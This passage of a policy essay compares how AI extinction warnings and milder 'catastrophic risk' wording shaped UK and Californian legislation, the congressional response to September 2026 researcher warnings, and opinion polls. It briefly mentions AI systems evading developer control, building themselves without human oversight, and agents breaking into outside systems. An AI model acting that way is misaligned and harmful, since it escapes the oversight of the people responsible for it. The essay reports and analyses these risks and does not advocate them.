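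NC12 defines catastrophic risk without numbers. The compromise must be reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or "severe, large-scale harm to human life". The amendment never mentions extinction, and it mentions superintelligence only near the end, as one possible cause of emergencies that ministers would have to cover in six-monthly reports.

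The bill's scope probably influenced the choice of words, since MPs can only add clauses that fall within it, and this bill concerned the security of networks. To fit that scope, NC12 covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. This would seem to exclude a model that a company was still testing in private, though people who fear extinction worry a good deal about such models.

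MPs debated the bill on 16 June. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists NC12 among dozens of proposed changes. MPs voted on three amendments that day, but not on NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In October the government added its own clause to the bill. Smith (2026) says in a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and make them test their models.

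By then Sobel had introduced a far more drastic proposal, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban superintelligence in the UK, with penalties of up to life in prison, and commit the country to seeking an international ban. The bill's definition covers AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition doesn't mention extinction either. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Sobel warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" when introducing the bill on 8 September.

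In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, more than 70 MPs and peers called superintelligence a "national and international security threat" and urged him to back the ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was nevertheless exploring narrower measures against national security risks. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon build itself without human control. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), calls for openness about risks, independent checks and an international agreement, but does not mention extinction or propose a ban.

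ControlAI thus spoke of extinction to get politicians' attention, but used the language of security in the laws it helped to write. Its campaign is weak evidence that legislators will act on extinction warnings alone, though it does show that they can keep talking after hearing one.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

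The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
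- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks, and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report safety concerns, and large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

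A law needs a testable threshold so that companies know when they have a duty and courts can decide whether they broke it. Lawyers can use evidence to dispute whether an incident injured 51 people. A duty to report incidents is useful only if it covers harms short of extinction. But a numerical threshold defines only which harms count. Someone still has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" before anything has happened, and SB 53 leaves much of that judgement to the developers. It sets no level of risk above which they may not release a model.

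The definition sets a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so it includes an incident that killed everyone and is wider than the usual meaning of the term. But the law requires the same paperwork for a risk of 51 deaths as for a risk of eight billion. The definition also leaves out harms that accumulate without a single incident. Mass unemployment would not meet it, nor would 60 separate suicides after conversations with chatbots. A gradual but permanent handover of power to AI systems might never meet it either.

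Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm" for mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or other harms of comparable gravity. It left "mass casualties" undefined, so SB 53 is more precise. The bills differed more in what they required. SB 1047 would have made developers submit to outside audits, build a shutdown capability into their models, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Its duties were much lighter, so the change from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk" can't explain the different outcomes.

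### Whether catastrophe is reason enough

The best argument for "catastrophic" is that governments already have enough reason to act without accepting any unusual view about extinction or the distant future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules. The agencies estimate what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and use this to value each death a policy can be expected to prevent, now at more than $10 million.

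As an invented example, suppose a programme cut by one in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that would kill all 330 million Americans. It would prevent 33,000 deaths on average (330 million / 10,000). If preventing each death is worth $10 million, the programme would be worth up to $330 billion, counting only Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that reasoning of this kind justifies the United States spending far more than it does now to guard against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They advise people who care greatly about future generations to make this argument in politics, because voters can accept it without sharing their philosophy.

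The cost-benefit argument doesn't remove the main disagreement, however. A legislator who thinks AI has no chance of killing millions will calculate a benefit of zero, whatever the disaster is called. The argument also justifies spending more easily than a ban. A ban would give up the medicines and economic growth that superintelligence might have brought, so the danger would have to be much more probable to justify it. And ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the future lives that extinction would prevent, which are some people's main reason for opposing it. Shulman and Thornley show only that a government can justify doing much more than it does now without counting those lives, not that they never matter.

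### Candour and the size of the remedy

Supporters of the word "extinction" answer that campaigners should say what they actually fear. Miotti says that ControlAI informs lawmakers "without mincing words", and argues that governments will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence unless they are truly convinced of the danger. A politician who has heard only about cyberattacks may feel misled after learning that the adviser wanted a worldwide ban for another reason.

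Speakers can be candid without all using the same word, though. Bruce Schneier signed the CAIS statement but doubts that AI threatens extinction, so he would be less honest if he led with extinction. A speaker with several sincere concerns can also raise them in any order and still be candid. Campaigners have a problem when they support a policy only because they fear extinction and hide that from the people they ask to vote for it. ControlAI avoids this by stating its reason openly, even when the draft law uses other terms.

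The choice of wording may also affect which remedies look proportionate. People can learn from a bounded disaster. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study the causes and regulators tighten the rules, and SB 53's incident reports could help in the same way. Extinction allows no second attempt, so if the chance is substantial, prevention has to work the first time, which points towards a halt or a treaty. Browne similarly argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that could end humanity, so all governments should be able to agree to prohibit it. For the same reason, ControlAI says on its US work page that it rejects policies that don't address extinction, including pauses on building data centres.

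The four legal texts suggest that the remedy is less closely tied to the word used for the danger than this. None of them defines the danger as extinction, but their remedies range from reports to life imprisonment.

| Text | Harm that counts | Main remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Audits, shutdown capability, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed |
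| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Published safety plans and incident reports | Became law |
| NC12 (2026) | Large-scale disruption, weakened national security or severe harm to life | Emergency shutdown | No Commons vote |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (2026) | Serious damage to UK security by AI that can overcome the authorities | Ban, with up to life in prison | Government declined to back it |

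ControlAI changed its main proposal while warning lawmakers about extinction throughout. Replying to readers in 2025, García Martínez described the proposal as a licensing system, run by a regulator with the power to prohibit superintelligence. A year later, ControlAI wanted Parliament itself to impose a ban. The word "extinction" may make a ban easier to defend, but legislators also need to believe that the danger is probable, that lesser measures would fail, and that other countries would comply.

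## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the response in Washington

ControlAI's advisers quoted scientists because they lacked scientific authority themselves. In September 2026, researchers at a leading AI company warned of extinction in their own names, and much of Congress responded within days.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies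 should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Some of his former colleagues confirmed this. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another current employee, wrote that extinction could come "in the next few years", according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

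Unlike the CAIS statement of 2023, these posts gave a probability and dates and made accusations. The researchers' claims differed, with Coxon's deadline about four years away and Hubinger's ten. The 10% was Hubinger's personal estimate, but *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) attributed double-digit odds to "Anthropic researchers" in general.

### What politicians said and proposed

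By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. The table draws on Solender's account and on BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

| Politician | Response |
|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | Promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Representative Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Pressed his bill requiring a "kill switch" that lets a person shut an AI system down |
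| Representative Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Said "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "prudent policymaking" |
| Senator Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI |
| Representative Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | Asked for a special session of Congress on AI |
| Senator Ted Cruz (Republican) | Pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" |
| President Donald Trump (Republican) | Said he had no concerns about extinction |
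| House Speaker Mike Johnson (Republican) | Scheduled a narrow bill on data centres |

Some of these proposals were older than the warnings. Lieu, who had signed the CAIS statement in 2023, had already introduced his kill-switch bill with Moran. Moran's words were cautious, but he too wanted the law to require an off switch in AI systems. Coxon's post gave such members an audience for what they already wanted, so their proposals are weak evidence that the warning changed anyone's mind.

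Luna and Gallego asked for a process instead of a particular rule, which is easier to support because a member can back a committee without deciding whether Hubinger's number is right. Lieu had also privately raised the idea of a select committee with the House Democratic leadership. Solender's sources thought it had wide support, although some members disliked it because it might intrude on existing committees' territory.

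Cruz, whose committee oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers, answered a question about extinction on a television talk show by talking about catastrophic risk. Politicians in Britain and California had also used milder terms than extinction in their legal texts. Cruz may have found the milder term easier to defend, or he may just have been describing the legislation accurately.

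Trump's dismissals grew sharper over several days. On 10 September he said that he was not worried and that his priority was staying ahead of China (Business Standard, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). A day later he called the concerns part of a "sick conspiracy" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*). A milder word than "extinction" might have drawn less scorn, but it would not have answered his objection about China, which applies to any slowdown, whatever the reason.

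The House leadership mostly did nothing. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Johnson gave no sign of wanting a broader AI bill in that time. Many Democrats were already saying they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

### The cost to credibility

A Democratic ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee, spoke to Solender anonymously about Coxon. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said, adding that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility.

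The remark comes from only one person, but it deserves more weight than its place near the end of a news story suggests. It is direct testimony that warnings of this kind can backfire, from a legislator in the party that was more receptive to them. Ranking members also tend to become committee chairs when their party wins a majority, as the Democrats did two months later. The lawmaker asked for anonymity, and colleagues who share the opinion have little reason to volunteer it while their party is calling for action, so public statements probably understate how common it is.

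However, the lawmaker objected to an "extreme prediction", which is a complaint about the claim as well as the word. A warning that AI had a 10% chance of killing a billion people within a decade might have fared no better. Coxon lost credibility with the lawmaker, who still agreed that Congress needed a better grasp of AI. The lawmaker also supported the select committee, one of the proposals Coxon's warning had helped to publicise, if only so that staff would not have to learn the subject.

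### Why the word's effect cannot be isolated

Campaigners and scientists had used the word "extinction" for years before September 2026, with less effect. Philip Ball, a science writer who rejects the warnings, makes this point in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, noting that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published on the danger in 2014, that Stephen Hawking had spoken of it often, and that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had appeared in 2025. If the same message drew a much bigger response in 2026, something else must explain the difference.

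At least three other things had changed. First, the speakers were insiders. One had just quit his job to speak, and another was responsible for part of the safety work he called unfinished.

Second, AI agents had recently broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. The incident had swayed Engagious' focus groups that summer, so it may have mattered a good deal. Congress had begun to respond to such events before Coxon wrote anything. Scribner lists several bills already under consideration on 9 September, including a Stop Rogue AI Act that Axios had covered six days earlier.

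The third change was the approaching election, which probably had mixed effects. It gave members of Congress a reason to be seen responding to a frightening story and gave Democrats a reason to blame Republicans for inaction. Representative Joe Morelle said that Republicans "should be ashamed". But the election also left little time for legislation and made it natural to promise action later.

The September episode shows that a blunt extinction warning can get a hearing in Congress under favourable conditions. It does not show whether a milder warning from the same people would have done as well or better, because no researcher has resigned in similar circumstances and warned of "catastrophe" instead.

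### What the public told pollsters

The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

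The corresponding figure from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), which surveyed 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, was 53%, ten points lower than the figure eleven months later. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, which may explain some or all of the gap. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it, because the combined margin of error for the difference is about four points (the square root of 3.1² + 2.2²).

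*Politico*'s headline figure of 63% includes everyone who chose the middle answer, "moderate". Without them it falls to 37%, and the apparent rise since 2025 becomes a drop of 16 points. The phrase "destroy humanity" is also vague. Some respondents may take it to mean that everyone dies, and others that civilisation collapses or machines take over.

A third poll shows how much the wording of a question can affect the result. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released two weeks after the *Politico* poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That is ten points above *Politico*'s figure, a difference as large as the supposed rise over the previous year. Opinion may have changed somewhat in those two weeks, but it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" about something than to call it a moderate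 risk.

Identifying a trend requires polls in which the same pollster repeats the same question. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, well before Coxon's resignation. Among liberals, the share worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

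Extinction used to concern liberals and conservatives about equally. Now it concerns liberals far more, which should worry anyone trying to build a coalition across parties. Conservatives have not become less worried, however, and the figures don't show when or why the two groups diverged, so Trump's remarks that month may have had nothing to do with it. The gap was smaller in the *Politico* poll, where 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk.

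Wording affected answers about remedies too. When *Politico* asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it for its benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac gave four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Presumably, many people who choose a pause over continued development would accept a milder option if a pollster offered it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

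The public still had other worries about AI after the warnings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In October, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but said he could do nothing about where AI was heading.

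### Whether doom sells the product

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk of extinction to advertise. A firm that says its product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors and customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quoted the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Sam Altman's position. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) noted that some signatories of the CAIS statement were profiting from the products they warned about.

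The same Los Angeles Times article quoted a different accusation from the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz. He speculated that the campaign might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and so gained a say when legislators wrote them. In this account, the AI companies want influence over the law, and their warnings are aimed more at Congress than at customers.

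Both charges returned with more force in 2026, when Anthropic was planning a share sale and had an obvious reason to want investors' attention. They fit Coxon poorly. He gave up his equity and said he was leaving the industry. The equity may have been modest after only four months at Anthropic, but he also gave up whatever he would have earned by staying. His public statement that his former employer was behaving irresponsibly is hard to explain as marketing, as is Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

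The point about lost equity does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs and presumably still had a financial interest in the company, or to the chief executives. Dario Amodei published an essay that September asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. A slowdown would hurt these companies somewhat, which counts against the idea that their warnings are pure advertising. This is a weaker answer to Kantrowitz, because a slowdown on terms that the leading companies negotiated could also protect them from newer rivals.

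Another reply is that scientists with no company to promote say the same. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and on 9 September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". His example is good evidence that people can hold the belief without a commercial motive.

Ball's version of the criticism doesn't require anyone to be lying. He argues that the industry has set the terms of public debate by promoting a story of brilliant men building technology that nobody else can understand, and that its leaders now seem to believe it themselves. Journalists then assume that the people who make AI must know best what it will do. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has complained about how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. Hinton's independence from Google doesn't answer this criticism, because he made his name building the technology.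 Ball's argument is a reason to examine the builders' arguments instead of accepting them on authority, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, since an argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it.

The public seems more willing than the critics to believe the warnings are sincere. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of humanity's end believe it, and 26% called the warnings marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, because someone who thinks that a company's leaders fear their own product and are building it anyway has good reason to distrust those leaders.

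### From September to December

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

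Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and *Politico* published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). They could also object that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

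In that test, "imminent" restricts the government more than "catastrophic" does. If officials accepted a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over that period, the chance would be about 1% in any one year and less than 0.1% in any one month. A judge could accept that estimate and still find that nothing was imminent. Replacing "catastrophic risk" with "extinction risk" would make the government's case harder, since it would have to prove a larger disaster. Removing "imminent", or making the company prove that its model was safe, would change far more.

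The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Their focus on present harms, two months after the most widely reported extinction warning yet, fits the low ranking of existential-risk messages in Seismic's test, although candidates may have chosen those subjects because they were local or because they already had policies on them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI had decided few races, but that groups campaigning for AI safety had done well and strong legislation had become much more likely.

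In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again demanded a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). His bill had not become law, and there is no sign that Congress had passed any other law in response to the September warnings. A bill from the new Congress will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
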